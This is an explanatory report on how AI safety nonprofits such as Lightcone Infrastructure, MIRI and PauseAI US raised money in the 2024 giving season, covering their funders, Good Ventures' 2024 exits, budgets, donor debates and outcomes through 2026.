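# AI safety nonprofits' fundraising appeals in the 2024 giving season

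## Who funded AI safety nonprofits, and what changed before the 2024 appeals

AI safety nonprofits are charities that try to lower the chance of advanced artificial intelligence causing a catastrophe. Some do technical research or train researchers. Others lobby governments or run the websites and buildings where people in the field meet. Most have little to sell and depend on grants and donations. Many donors decide their annual gifts during the giving season, which includes November and December, partly for tax reasons. In those months of 2024, several of the nonprofits asked readers of two online forums, LessWrong and the EA Forum, for money. LessWrong is about reasoning and AI, and the EA Forum is the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time.

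A handful of grantmakers supplied most of the money for AI safety nonprofits, and one of them was far larger than the rest.

### The funders and their scale in 2024

The large funder was Open Philanthropy, which investigated possible grants and recommended them mainly to Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The couple supplied the money and made the final decisions. Good Ventures has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, and the couple have given away more than $5 billion through it.

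Open Philanthropy has published two figures for its AI safety spending in 2024. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (2025), its chief executive, Alexander Berger, put spending on technical AI safety research projects at roughly $50 million and admitted that this pace was too slow. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), published after Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in late 2025, gives a wider total of $168 million. That total also covers security and fieldbuilding, meaning the courses, fellowships and meeting places that bring people into the field, so it is the better measure for most of the groups that appealed.

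The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) came next. Its main funder, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, relies on invited outsiders called recommenders rather than conventional programme officers. In *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) describes their job as judging how worthwhile a donation to each applicant would be, given Tallinn's goals.

Each recommender enters a marginal utility function for every applicant, a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do at each level of funding. Suppose a recommender has $300,000 to place. Group A's first $100,000 would keep its only researcher employed, which the recommender rates at 10 units of good per dollar. Any more would pay for a nicer office, rated at 2 units. The recommender rates Group B at 6 units per dollar up to $250,000. Group A then gets $100,000 and Group B gets $200,000, even if Group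 A has the better record. In the field, a "marginal donation" means the next sum given, judged by what it adds rather than by the organisation's average achievement. Tallinn enters similar curves for the recommenders to set how much of his money each one allocates, and he can adjust the final amounts.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2024 round had twelve recommenders, six on a Main Track and three each on tracks named Fairness and Freedom. According to the fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), each grantee's total was the sum of the three tracks' recommendations and that of a simulated extra member who averaged everyone's curves. An applicant therefore did not need broad agreement; Palisade Research received its whole $586,000 from the Main Track, and the Topos Institute its whole $213,000 from the Freedom Track. The round came to $19.86 million, all from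 Tallinn, above the advance estimate of $5 million to $15 million. The fund also published *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024) to show other donors what they could usefully add.

A smaller round that year, on hardware safeguards for AI chips, distributed $4.1 million, including $2.7 million from Tallinn. SFF organised about $41 million in funding in 2024, according to a copy of its front page kept by the Longterm Wiki, though some of that went to other causes. In 2025, AI received 86% of the fund's $34 million, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025).

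The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) pooled donations from the public and made small grants, often to individuals, to reduce catastrophic risks. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024), in *May 2023 to March 2024*, reported 141 grants worth $5.36 million over eleven months, an average of about $38,000 each. The fund's managers approved roughly one in five applications.

Donations from individuals are the hardest to estimate. Some donors gave directly and others gave through Manifund, a website where projects post funding requests and donors comment in public. Even the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a directory of the field's grantmakers, has no total for individual donations.

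For part of 2022 the field had another very large backer, the FTX Future Fund, which drew on the fortune of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The fund closed when the exchange collapsed in November 2022. Moskovitz later wrote on the EA Forum that FTX's arrival had felt like momentum towards a field with many funders, and that the feeling had gone. By 2024 Open Philanthropy's AI safety commitments were about four times the total funding SFF organised and about thirty times the LTFF's payout. The SFF and LTFF totals include non-AI grants.

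### The Good Ventures decision of June 2024

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would leave "a handful of sub-causes", which made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. It was not closing any whole programme and generally planned to keep increasing its giving in the areas where it already worked, but by default it would not enter new causes in the near term. The foundation said that it, not Open Philanthropy's staff, had made the decision. It apologised to the grantees and said the exits did not reflect the value of their work.

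Good Ventures attributed the change to limits on its leaders' attention. It had expanded quickly to reach a "spend-down" rate, the pace at which Moskovitz and Tuna could give away their fortune in their lifetimes. Its leaders had not planned properly for the time each new cause would take. They now wanted fewer strategies, ones on which they felt "more bought in". They conceded that they were very likely passing up significant opportunities, and hoped other donors would take some of them on.

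A grantee could learn little from either percentage, because both describe the funder's budget, not the grantee's. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* puts Open Philanthropy's total giving in 2025 at around $1 billion, and Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that giving rose by over 50% that year. That suggests roughly $650 million in 2024, of which, on Berger's figures, about 85% came from Good Ventures. Five per cent of that share is a little under $30 million, or about five times what the LTFF paid out in eleven months. The true cut may have been well below this ceiling, but a funder of this size can cut a small share of its giving and still leave a gap that smaller funders cannot fill.

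Good Ventures had supported much of the work on farmed invertebrates and wild animals at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, over the previous eighteen months. After Good Ventures withdrew, another foundation, The Navigation Fund, committed to sustaining the insect work through 2026, but the other invertebrate and wild animal projects had no secure funding.

The harm from such a loss depends on an organisation's runway, which is how long it can operate on the money it has. A group with $600,000 that spends $100,000 a month has a runway of six months. SFF runs its main process only once or twice a year, so a group that loses its largest funder just after a round closes may run out of money before the next round's grants are paid.

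### Which exits touched AI safety

Good Ventures did not name the sub-causes it was dropping in its announcement, so EA Forum readers compiled a list from what they had heard. The list included wild animal welfare and invertebrate welfare (including farmed shrimp), which are unrelated to AI. The total farm animal welfare budget was not due to shrink, because money from the dropped strategies would go to others in the same area.

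The list also included digital minds research, the study of whether AI systems could have experiences or interests that matter morally, rather than whether they are dangerous. Berger described it as a possible new area that Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore but Good Ventures would not fund, so its exclusion partly meant that new funding never began.

Within AI safety, the cuts affected the rationality community, the people around LessWrong. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong's parent organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, said his organisation had lost its funding. He described the policy as closer to a blacklist of a community than a choice of priorities. Moskovitz took this as an accusation of dishonesty, which he rejected, but he agreed that he had cut broadly after trying and failing to separate good grants from bad ones individually.

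Habryka also claimed that Open Philanthropy had become unwilling to fund US policy groups anywhere near the political right. Others on the forum disputed this, and one pointed to a 2021 grant to an arm of the American Conservative Union. That grant predates the change and concerned criminal justice, so it is weak evidence about AI policy in 2024.

Later in 2024, Open Philanthropy stopped paying stipends to undergraduates who organised AI safety groups, though it kept covering the groups' expenses. Its staff linked the overhaul of university funding only loosely to Good Ventures' wish to fund a narrower set of strategies, and said that student groups were not among the areas Good Ventures was exiting.

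### The dispute over "capacity"

Several people on the EA Forum did not believe the explanation about attention. One asked why digital minds should take more of anyone's time than technical AI safety research, and thought "limited capacity" sounded like a euphemism. Habryka guessed that Moskovitz and Tuna did not find the work valuable and that Open Philanthropy had no time to convince them. He suspected that reputation and a dislike of projects that seemed weird also mattered.

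Moskovitz replied that he thought the dropped areas were valuable in expectation. He at first agreed with the point about reputation and weirdness, then withdrew his agreement because he thought readers had misunderstood it as being only about public relations. He was concerned about "energy, attention, stress, political influence", all scarcer than money. For example, he had thought about insect welfare for a long time without becoming convinced that it deserved resources over chickens, cows or pigs, and would rather someone who felt strongly about it took over. He worried that digital minds research encouraged people to think that AI safety was about machines becoming conscious and turning on us.

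He also did not think giving through an intermediary would shield him from blame. In 2019, Good Ventures had made a grant for unrelated work to a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, a controversial San Francisco district attorney. People in the city still blamed him for Boudin, whom he had not voted for.

These replies concede a good part of the critics' case, since they acknowledge disagreement about the grants and concern for reputation. Still, capacity was a real constraint. Moskovitz argued that a grant demands more of a donor who doubts it ("if I am lacking conviction, that is a harder expenditure"), and if so, lack of time and lack of belief are hard to separate. The announcement's more serious omission was the loss of trust. Moskovitz wrote that he had disagreed with the results of past grants too often to defer by default, and that he did not sufficiently trust Open Philanthropy's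 judgement either. Grantees who had read these comments would have started looking for another funder, while those who had read only that leaders were busy might reasonably have waited for them to have more time.

Habryka also argued that the strange ideas now losing support had attracted donors such as Tallinn and the cryptocurrency founders Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb, so abandoning those ideas would reduce the field's funding from other sources. He held Open Philanthropy largely responsible for the concentration of funding, because it had declined to fund, and had discouraged, his work on SFF and on Lightspeed Grants, a programme meant to bring in donors besides Tallinn. Another commenter disagreed, arguing that Tallinn already wanted to give and that a grant programme using Open Philanthropy's money would hardly be independent of it. Moskovitz regretted any discouragement and accepted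 a good deal of responsibility for the lost time.

Few people disputed that relying heavily on one funder was dangerous. Berger, who passed on the news to the EA Forum, called it "a structural risk", especially for work on global catastrophic risks. He said Open Philanthropy would now set a higher bar for grants that drew on Good Ventures' limited attention, and he expected this to make marginal opportunities look stronger for other funders. While a very large donor funds nearly everything promising, the next donor finds mostly weaker projects. Once the large donor withdraws from some areas for reasons unrelated to merit, good projects there lack money, and a modest gift may decide whether one of them continues. It does not follow that any particular group left without money is a good one.

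### From the partial reopening to late 2026

On 1 October 2025 Open Philanthropy reported that Good Ventures was again willing to support digital minds work. The foundation would also consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy grants and a few smaller areas, such as research on the long-run future, case by case. Widening the range of right-of-centre grants implies an earlier restriction, which lends some support to Habryka's complaint. Open Philanthropy did not consider this a huge change, because it could now take such proposals to other donors. Some donors had already offered to fund digital minds work. In May 2025 Longview Philanthropy, The Navigation Fund and Macroscopic Ventures announced a joint programme in *Digital sentience funding opportunities*.

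Coefficient Giving kept its promise to increase giving overall, at least for AI safety. It committed $351 million in 2025, twice as much as in 2024, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million.

AI safety nonprofits have come to rely somewhat less on Coefficient Giving. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimates that it supplied nearly three quarters of the listed funding in 2025 and will supply a little over half in 2026, though these estimates count some money twice. Most of the difference comes from Longview, which advises wealthy donors, and from the new OpenAI Foundation.

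Moskovitz and Habryka have also found a way to work together. In July 2026, Habryka launched a platform on which several funders can share evaluators and split the cost of grants (Habryka 2026, *Lightcone Commons*). His provisional list of backers for the first round included about $5 million from Moskovitz and $10 million from Tallinn, whose contribution was conditional on others matching it.

The LTFF closed in August 2026, partly because its managers wanted to do other work. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* also cites the many grantmakers that had since entered the field and the legal difficulty of making unusual grants from inside a larger charity. About $2.8 million of the remaining money was to go to existing applicants and similar projects, much of it through Lightcone Commons. About $0.9 million more was to seed a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which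 has a new full-time team and takes donations of any size.

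## Lightcone Infrastructure's request for $3 million for LessWrong and Lighthaven

In the 2024 giving season, Lightcone Infrastructure asked the public for $3 million. It had lost its Open Philanthropy money when Good Ventures stopped funding the rationality community. Lightcone's small team builds and runs LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, a sister site for technical research. Lightcone also owns and runs Lighthaven, a conference campus of about 30,000 square feet in Berkeley, California. *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, the long post in which Habryka made the request, gives the campus's accounts and several estimates of how much good Lightcone does per dollar.

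### The budget and the three milestones

Lightcone had about $200,000 in the bank, less than a month's runway at its expected spending. It needed $3 million for the next twelve months and about $2 million a year after that. The first year's need was higher because it included two annual interest payments of $1 million each on the Lighthaven mortgage, which Lightcone took out with Jaan Tallinn. Lightcone had negotiated to move the November 2024 payment to March 2025, and the next payment was due in November 2025.

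Habryka split the target into three milestones of $1 million. The first would cover the late payment and keep Lightcone running until May 2025. The second would carry it to the November payment, and the third would cover that payment and the rest of the year. He said that missing an interest payment would leave Lightcone close to bankruptcy. Lightcone owned outright a neighbouring building worth about $1 million, but was struggling to find a bank that would lend against it.

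The campus was a former hotel that Lightcone bought for $16.5 million and spent at least $6 million renovating. Habryka planned it when money was easier to find and FTX was encouraging him to expand. He did not expect it to cover its costs then, but by late 2024 he thought it could. The first two columns below come from the 2024 appeal, and the third comes from Lightcone's December 2025 appeal.

| Lighthaven | 2024 result | 2025 forecast | 2025 result |
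|---|---|---|---|
| Upkeep, staffing and taxes | $1.6M | $1.6M | $2.6M |
| Interest for the year | $1.0M | $1.0M | $1.0M |
| Revenue | $1.8M | $2.6M | $3.2M |
| Shortfall | $0.8M | none | $0.4M |

Habryka underestimated both revenue and costs in 2024 and 2025. He had originally expected $1 million of revenue and $0.8 million of upkeep in 2024. Each was $0.8 million higher, so the loss matched the forecast. In 2025, revenue was $0.6 million above the forecast and upkeep was $1 million above it. About $300,000 of the 2025 cost was property tax, which Lightcone may get back if it wins an exemption.

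### Why the old funders could not fill the gap

The FTX Future Fund, Open Philanthropy and SFF had supplied most of Lightcone's grants. The FTX Future Fund no longer existed, and after a lawsuit Lightcone returned about half of the FTX money and spent another 15% of it on legal fees. Good Ventures would no longer accept recommendations to fund Lightcone. SFF remained, but about half of its recommenders usually had to recuse themselves because they were friends with Lightcone's staff.

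The FTX settlement also reduced what SFF could provide. Tallinn and SFF's parent organisation had contributed $1.7 million to the settlement and treated part of it as an advance on future donations. Tallinn would pay only half of whatever SFF's recommenders awarded Lightcone until the withheld halves added up to $1.29 million. An award of $600,000, for example, would give Lightcone $300,000 and reduce its remaining obligation by the same amount.

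From this Lightcone Infrastructure estimated, "extremely roughly", that it had one sixth of its 2022 funding left. Two of its three funders had gone, and SFF, the one that remained, was withholding half of its awards. The estimate is correct only if the three funders had given equal amounts. It also leaves out individual donors, although Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb had given $1 million each in 2023. The withholding was also temporary. It would end once SFF's awards reached $2.58 million, and would recover less than Lightcone had already received. One sixth is therefore a reasonable guess at the institutional cash available in the short term, but it exaggerates the lasting loss. Lightcone had also cut its spending from $8 million a year to $3 million, so a sixth of its old income would have covered more than a sixth of its new costs.

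Habryka argued that the gap made Lightcone an unusually good opportunity, because the funders who knew it best still thought it was worth funding but were held back by other constraints. Eli Rose, who had worked on Open Philanthropy's grants to Lightcone, partly confirmed this in a comment that Lightcone Infrastructure quoted in 2025. Rose thought LessWrong had been strongly positive for AI safety and that many readers could reasonably count Lightcone among their best options. But Good Ventures had left before Open Philanthropy decided whether to keep funding Lightcone and how much to give, and Rose was unsure what Open Philanthropy would have decided. The earlier grants are therefore good evidence that Lightcone's past work was worth funding, but Rose's uncertainty makes them weaker evidence that its old funders would have paid for the next year.

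### The case for cost-effectiveness

Habryka wrote that he knew of no organisation more cost-effective than Lightcone over the previous five years at reducing existential risk from AI (human extinction or a comparable disaster), though he could not claim this with great confidence. Unusually for a fundraising appeal, he also said that the wider community around LessWrong had probably done harm on a similar scale to its good, and that he was unsure which was greater. He credited Lightcone with reducing the harm.

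His main evidence came from two surveys in which Open Philanthropy asked people it thought were doing valuable work what had helped them get there. From the 2020 survey, which had about 200 respondents, Open Philanthropy estimated that LessWrong had cost $46 per "impact point", a measure that gave more weight to respondents whose work looked more important. The figure was $88 for 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity, and $223 for the Centre for Effective Altruism and the EA Forum combined. Only SPARC, a mostly volunteer-run programme, had a lower figure, at $9. The comparison covered a short and uneven list of organisations, which Open Philanthropy chose partly by whether it could easily get their budgets.

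The 2023 survey had about 350 respondents. Open Philanthropy shared only the number of times respondents named each influence, so Habryka divided those counts by his own spending estimates. He gave the survey period as 2020 to early 2023, but the published ratios imply a different number of years for each row. For 80,000 Hours, 125 mentions at 6.4 per million dollars implies total spending of $19.5 million, or about 3.3 years at $6 million a year. The row for university groups implies 3.6 years. The last column below uses 3.25 years for every row.

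| Project | Mentions | Yearly budget | Published mentions per $M | Years implied | Recomputed mentions per $M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcone, with LessWrong | 55 | $2.3M | 6.8 | 3.5 | 7.4 |
| 80,000 Hours | 125 | $6M | 6.4 | 3.3 | 6.4 |
| University groups | 90 | $5M | 5.0 | 3.6 | 5.5 |
| Effective altruism conferences | 70 | $6M | 3.6 | 3.2 | 3.6 |

The correction increases Lightcone's lead over 80,000 Hours from 6% to 15%. Choosing another common period would change all the ratios but not their order. Still, a 15% lead is small for data like these. Lightcone's 55 mentions combine 40 for LessWrong with 15 for its other work, and one person could name both. If everyone in the smaller group had also named LessWrong, only 40 people would have named anything by Lightcone, or 5.4 per million dollars. That would put it behind 80,000 Hours and just behind the university groups. Habryka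 called the exercise "an abuse of numbers" and concluded only that Lightcone was competitive with the best alternatives, which is about as much as the table supports.

The table also divides all of Lightcone's past influence by all of its past spending, which does not measure the effect of an additional donation. A marginal donation in 2024 would pay for things like mortgage interest, moderation and new features. Much of LessWrong's influence came from essays that other people wrote, often without pay, and an extra $100,000 for the team would not produce proportionally more of them. Rose made a similar point and guessed that returns might diminish three to ten times more steeply for LessWrong than for many other grantees, but called the number "very made-up". Rose also said the surveys were poor at detecting harm because Open Philanthropy had invited people whom these projects had mostly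 helped.

The average matters more if Lightcone would otherwise close, since donors would then be paying to keep the whole site and campus. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gave $3,000 on roughly this basis. He thought money beyond the $3 million needed to avoid heavy cuts was probably worth less than some other opportunities. On this view, a gift's value depended heavily on how much others gave, which nobody could know in early December.

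Lightcone Infrastructure had a more direct measure of Lighthaven's value. It asked many event organisers for the most they would pay, then charged them halfway between that and its own extra cost of hosting. On average, the organisers valued an event at twice the extra cost. For example, if an event cost Lightcone $10,000 to host, an organiser willing to pay up to $20,000 would be charged $15,000, so the event would be worth a third more to them than its price. Applying that ratio to expected revenue of $2.8 million gives the campus a value of about $3.7 million a year, well above its costs at the time. The figure may be too low, because organisers had a reason to understate their maximum. But it assumes the ratio from negotiated bookings holds for all bookings, and it matters to a donor only if the organisations renting the campus are themselves worth funding.

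### Objections in the comments

One reader thought LessWrong's existing value was immense but that paying for more features might make it worse. The reader found the pages increasingly busy and did not like the idea of AI writing tools and tutors. Habryka replied that without active development the site would probably die within three or four years. He said the original LessWrong had declined even though moderators kept the servers running and fixed bugs, partly because it never adapted to mobile phones. He also posted screenshots showing that the page had become simpler over the past year. The reader became more optimistic about the spending but was still doubtful about the current AI features. The original site's decline is a reason to keep a development team, but much weaker support for any particular feature.

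Another commenter, Czynski, argued that LessWrong's growth was no benefit if it drew writers and discussion away from independent blogs, and that its voting system encouraged groupthink. Someone tested the first claim by counting comments on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, which had 284 over about three months in 2017, before LessWrong's relaunch, and 259 over two months in 2020. The 2020 posts drew even more comments on LessWrong. This is evidence against the claim that LessWrong drew discussion away from existing blogs, but it comes from one popular writer and cannot show how many blogs were never started because of LessWrong.

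Several donors wanted to fund only the website or only the campus. Habryka said he would listen to donors' preferences but could not separate the money, because the same staff worked on both and a missed mortgage payment would endanger everything. When a donor of $500 worried that most of the money would go to Lighthaven, Habryka replied that this was backwards, since the campus nearly paid for itself, and the donor doubled the gift. But Habryka had left out the late interest payment. A colleague who included it, along with the staff time spent on Lighthaven, put the campus's share at just under half of the year's donations.

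A pseudonymous reader noted that Lightcone had budgeted $1.4 million for six core staff, or about $230,000 each, and suggested halving their pay. Habryka answered that Lightcone had already halved pay, on average, for the past six to eight months, and that he had given up his own salary and donated about $300,000. He added that the $230,000 included taxes, insurance, food and office space, and that actual salaries were about 20% lower. His usual policy was to pay about 70% of what someone could earn in industry, and he expected to lose people if the cuts continued. When the same reader suggested charging regular customers more, Habryka said he had already begun to bargain harder and planned to raise prices, though he doubted the bargaining had brought in more money.

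Habryka also claimed that Lightcone could cut its spending by at most about 20%, even if it dismissed its specialist software engineers and a third of its core staff. This is plausible, since a third of $1.4 million is about $470,000, and the engineers' pay could bring the saving to $600,000, a fifth of $3 million. But the percentage is low because $2 million of that year's budget was interest. In an ordinary year, with a budget of $2 million, the same cuts would save 30%. Habryka also assumed that Lightcone would keep the campus, the cost that several of these readers most wanted to avoid.

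### What Lightcone received, and the 2025 appeal

Lightcone Infrastructure reported on 19 January 2025 that the appeal had raised just over $2.1 million by the time it closed, and Habryka expected another $100,000 to $200,000. About 600 people donated. The appeal missed its $3 million target but passed the second milestone. Habryka thought Lightcone would probably have closed or made very large cuts if it had not reached that milestone. In mid-2025, further money from SFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund, a sister fund of the LTFF, allowed Lightcone to make the late interest payment without borrowing.

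Lightcone received about $3.1 million in donations in 2025, almost exactly what it spent beyond its revenue. About $1.7 million went to LessWrong and other projects, $0.4 million to Lighthaven's shortfall for the year, and $1 million to the late interest. So about 45% of donations went to the campus, close to the colleague's estimate. The original $3 million budget was a good forecast of the total, even though Lighthaven did not break even.

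In December 2025 Lightcone again had less than a month's runway. It said it needed about $2 million for 2026, with no late payment to make, and would probably close and sell Lighthaven if it raised less than $1.4 million. If it raised between $1.4 million and $2 million, it would try to borrow against the neighbouring building. SFF offered to add 12.5% to donations of up to $2.6 million, a rate that would have been 25% without the FTX repayment. Lighthaven was also about to lose MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers that had brought in about $1.2 million of its 2025 revenue. Habryka still expected the campus's revenue to rise by $100,000 to $200,000 in 2026, though he had until recently hoped for a bigger increase.

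The new appeal relied heavily on *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about the near future of AI, whose website Lightcone had built. Habryka noted that people had spent more hours on it than on 80,000 Hours' content, according to that charity's latest report, and that 80,000 Hours spends about $15 million a year. He gave Lightcone 30% of the credit and concluded that this would justify its whole budget two or three times over. The scenario's writers put Lightcone's share closer to 15%, which would justify roughly one year's budget. Both estimates depend on an hour with the scenario being worth as much as an hour of career advice, and on the scenario's influence being good, which Habryka thought likely but far from obvious.

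Samin (2025) argued in *Reasons against donating to Lightcone Infrastructure* that the organisation spent far more than LessWrong needed and used its resources in ways that some donors would reject. The main example was an event at Lighthaven where Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke. Habryka replied that an outside group had invited Altman, and that he would not ban speakers for disagreeing with him. He said he did choose clients by whether their work seemed good for the world, and would charge a large premium for an event that helped OpenAI build more powerful AI. Samin pointed out that in 2024 Habryka had spoken of a fair price and "maybe somewhat more as a tax". Habryka said the policy had never changed. But a donor reading the 2024 statement would not have expected a large premium, so Samin had reason to ask for a clearer policy.

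By Habryka's figures, LessWrong's servers cost about $120,000 a year, and the four or so people who develop and moderate it cost about $800,000. The two sides disagreed about whether most of that staff work was necessary. If it was not, LessWrong could be run for much less, but Habryka thought the decline of other internet forums showed that the work was needed.

Samin also accused Habryka of being an untrustworthy partner. Samin had told him about another group's plans and afterwards asked him not to use the information against that group. Habryka refused, saying that people should ask for such conditions in advance. *Sharing information about Lightcone Infrastructure*, an expanded version of the post, presents this as a breach of good-faith cooperation. Neither of them has said publicly what the information was, so outsiders cannot easily judge the matter. LessWrong users downvoted the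 original post to a score of −60.

A donor who had given $100,000 the year before declined for a different reason. He still thought LessWrong deserved support, but was unenthusiastic about Lightcone's newer work on public influence and on a report about reforming the Democratic Party. Applying the marginal argument to staff time instead of money, he suspected that one or two people could maintain the site while the rest of the team did research or built something new.

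Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser*, the appeal's main donation page, shows $1,457,155 raised towards the $2 million goal. The total was probably higher, since some donors gave by other routes and SFF's contribution was additional. Lightcone stayed open, and by July 2026 it was running the Lightcone Commons grantmaking platform.

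## MIRI, PauseAI US, AI Safety Camp and ARENA: what each needed and received

Lightcone had less than a month's money left when it appealed. Four other groups addressed the same readers that winter, and their finances varied widely. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had more than two years of reserves, and ARENA, a training programme, had a recent grant from Open Philanthropy. PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, could pay its staff only until the end of December. AI Safety Camp, which helps newcomers try out research, had almost no money for its next edition.

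### MIRI

MIRI, founded in 2000, spent most of its history on technical alignment research, the study of how to build AI far smarter than people without causing a catastrophe. It began to scale back this work in late 2020, and came to believe the whole field was moving too slowly. In 2023 it turned to public communication and policy. It now wants governments to agree to suspend work on the most advanced AI.

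MIRI ran no formal fundraiser in 2024. It had planned one, its first since 2019, but it expected to finish the year with $16 million and to spend $6.5 million to $7 million in 2025 (MIRI, 2024). The $16 million would last 27 to 30 months, and MIRI aims to have enough for at least 24. It had spent less than expected during the year, and its reserves, mostly in stocks and bonds, had grown with the market.

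MIRI said it had no urgent need for money but invited donations anyway, because it did not know whether the people who had funded alignment research in 2019 would also fund communication and policy. It saw donations over the next few months as an early sign of how far it could expand. However, saying it had no urgent need gave even supporters a reason to donate elsewhere, so a weak response would have revealed little about the new strategy. MIRI's total revenue for 2024 was $1.53 million, according to Longterm Wiki's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — Revenue* (2026), which draws on MIRI's tax filing. Longterm Wiki's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — Annual Cash Burn* (2026) lists expenses of $6.51 million, about $0.9 million more than MIRI had projected in its update.

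One reader looked for MIRI's output that year and found two policy papers and four media appearances. In a reply on MIRI's LessWrong post (2024), a member of the communications team said the list was incomplete but agreed that public output had been "quite small". MIRI had spent much of the year hiring and training staff, and a book was forthcoming.

The book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, became a bestseller in 2025, though it cost MIRI far more than it earned. That December MIRI held the postponed fundraiser. MIRI (2025) expected to end the year with $10 million and to spend about $8 million in 2026, with an upper estimate above $10 million. It set a target of $6 million, which would bring its funds to $16 million, enough for two years at $8 million a year. SFF would match the first $1.6 million of donations one for one, so donors had to give the other $4.4 million. A stretch target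 of $10 million would have paid for faster hiring and more experiments.

Donors gave $1.8 million, which secured the whole match and brought the total to $3.4 million, or 57% of the target. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) calls this the organization's largest fundraiser ever. Before 31 December, donors had given about $1.22 million and $380,000 of the match was still unclaimed, so late donors had good reason to think that SFF would double their gifts. About $582,000 arrived that day, and donations passed the match limit by about $200,000. If any one donor who gave less than that had not donated, MIRI would still have received the full match.

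Of roughly 350 donors, 155 had given before, and they supplied 62% of the money. This suggests that many past supporters accepted the new strategy, although the figures do not separate those who had paid for alignment research from those who first gave after the change. MIRI also noted that cryptocurrency prices had fallen, which may have held back some of its traditional donors.

Small donors alone could not have paid for the expansion, since $1.8 million is less than a quarter of the 2026 budget. In January 2026 an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to complete the target, and shortly afterwards Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million, more than five times the total from December donors. MIRI said it had roughly tripled its reserves. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists Open Philanthropy among its largest past contributors, so Moskovitz's money had supported MIRI's earlier research too.

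### PauseAI US and PauseAI Global

PauseAI US organises protests and lobbies Congress for an international treaty to pause development of frontier AI, the most capable systems. Its founder, Holly Elmore, expected the group to have most of its effect by making milder safety measures look reasonable. The group had received several speculation grants, quick awards that SFF's advisers can make before a main round, but nothing in the main round itself. PauseAI US (2024) said this had caught Elmore "off-guard", and asked for $150,000 to last until mid-2025.

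The request fits the group's stated costs. Salaries came to $260,000 a year, events to between $7,500 and $15,000, and other operating costs to about $24,000. Half of the total is $146,000 to $149,500. The money would pay three staff to hold a protest each quarter, hand out flyers monthly, expand the lobbying and build a website for recruiting volunteers. If the appeal failed, Elmore intended to keep the organisation running on little more than a living wage for one person, so donations would mainly affect its size.

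PauseAI US (2024) reported raising $100,000, "more than a third of 2025 in runway". Its donation ledger at Manifund lists twelve gifts that add up to exactly that sum, one of $90,000 and eleven totaling $10,000. Manifund took 5% for letting the group use its charitable status while the group waited for its own. The remaining $95,000 would last a little under four months, about two months less than Elmore had sought, unless the group also received gifts outside Manifund.

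The large gift was one bitcoin from Greg Colbourn, who thought that people would survive the next five to ten years only if governments stopped anyone from developing human-level AI. He was disappointed that the big funders still focused on technical safety. Without his gift, the appeal would have raised 7% of its target, which is weak evidence of broad support among donors, at least on Manifund.

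One commenter was confident about PauseAI US's protests but less sure about its lobbying. Other safety groups already talked to policymakers, so the commenter asked what PauseAI US would add and why its lobbyist, Felix De Simone, would be good at the job. De Simone replied that he had met with about 60 state legislative offices during environmental campaigns in Massachusetts and California, and that both states had passed the bills. He had met with 16 congressional offices since August and planned to meet with more than 50 others in the next six months. Many offices had never heard of the risk of losing control of AI, so he thought an early visitor could shape their views. The other groups mostly wanted domestic regulation, whereas he argued for a treaty and against an arms race with China.

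Elmore added that a bolder demand, backed by volunteers, would make more cautious lobbyists' requests seem safe. These answers show that De Simone had relevant experience and a distinct message, but they don't yet show an effect, because the number of meetings doesn't indicate whether any office changed its position.

Another commenter worried that public campaigning would polarise the debate over AI, and asked how a second Trump administration would change the work. Elmore called PauseAI US "an avowedly bipartisan org" and said it would protest and lobby for the same proposal whoever was in office. If people became less receptive to the message, Elmore said, that would be a reason to stay. This answered the question about the election better than the worry about polarisation, since a group can welcome both parties and still turn one of them against its cause. De Simone addressed polarisation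 more directly by deliberately meeting members of both parties and describing a pause as "pro-safe innovation".

Some commenters suspected that SFF's refusal reflected Jaan Tallinn's investments in the AI companies DeepMind and Anthropic. Elmore said that Tallinn let others choose the grants because of this conflict of interest, but that those people might favour the industry without realising it. Another commenter doubted that the conflict was why he delegated the choice. PauseAI US was still waiting for SFF's feedback, so nobody in the discussion knew the fund's reasons.

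Elmore has also blamed politics for the lack of money. In a post asking for votes in the EA Forum's Donation Election, PauseAI US described itself as a political organisation that many charitable funders exclude. Elmore later claimed that Open Philanthropy had given nonsensical reasons for not exploring pause advocacy and had really been serving Anthropic's interests, but offered no evidence of that motive. One forum user replied that people could disagree about how well a pause movement would work and how much safety researchers could achieve inside AI companies. Elmore thought the disagreement also came from people in the field wanting to keep their reputation with the industry and their access to it. Moskovitz's $10 million gift to MIRI, which also wants an international halt, is some evidence against a general hostility to the idea. But the gift came years after the refusal, and a personal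 gift is weak evidence of how Open Philanthropy's staff had reached their decision.

PauseAI US survived, and according to Elmore, its yearly budget had grown to $440,000 and it aimed to raise $1 million in 2026, partly to hire beyond its three staff. In May 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI, announced a $200,000 grant to the group in *PauseAI US* (2026). The grant would cover a little over five months at that budget.

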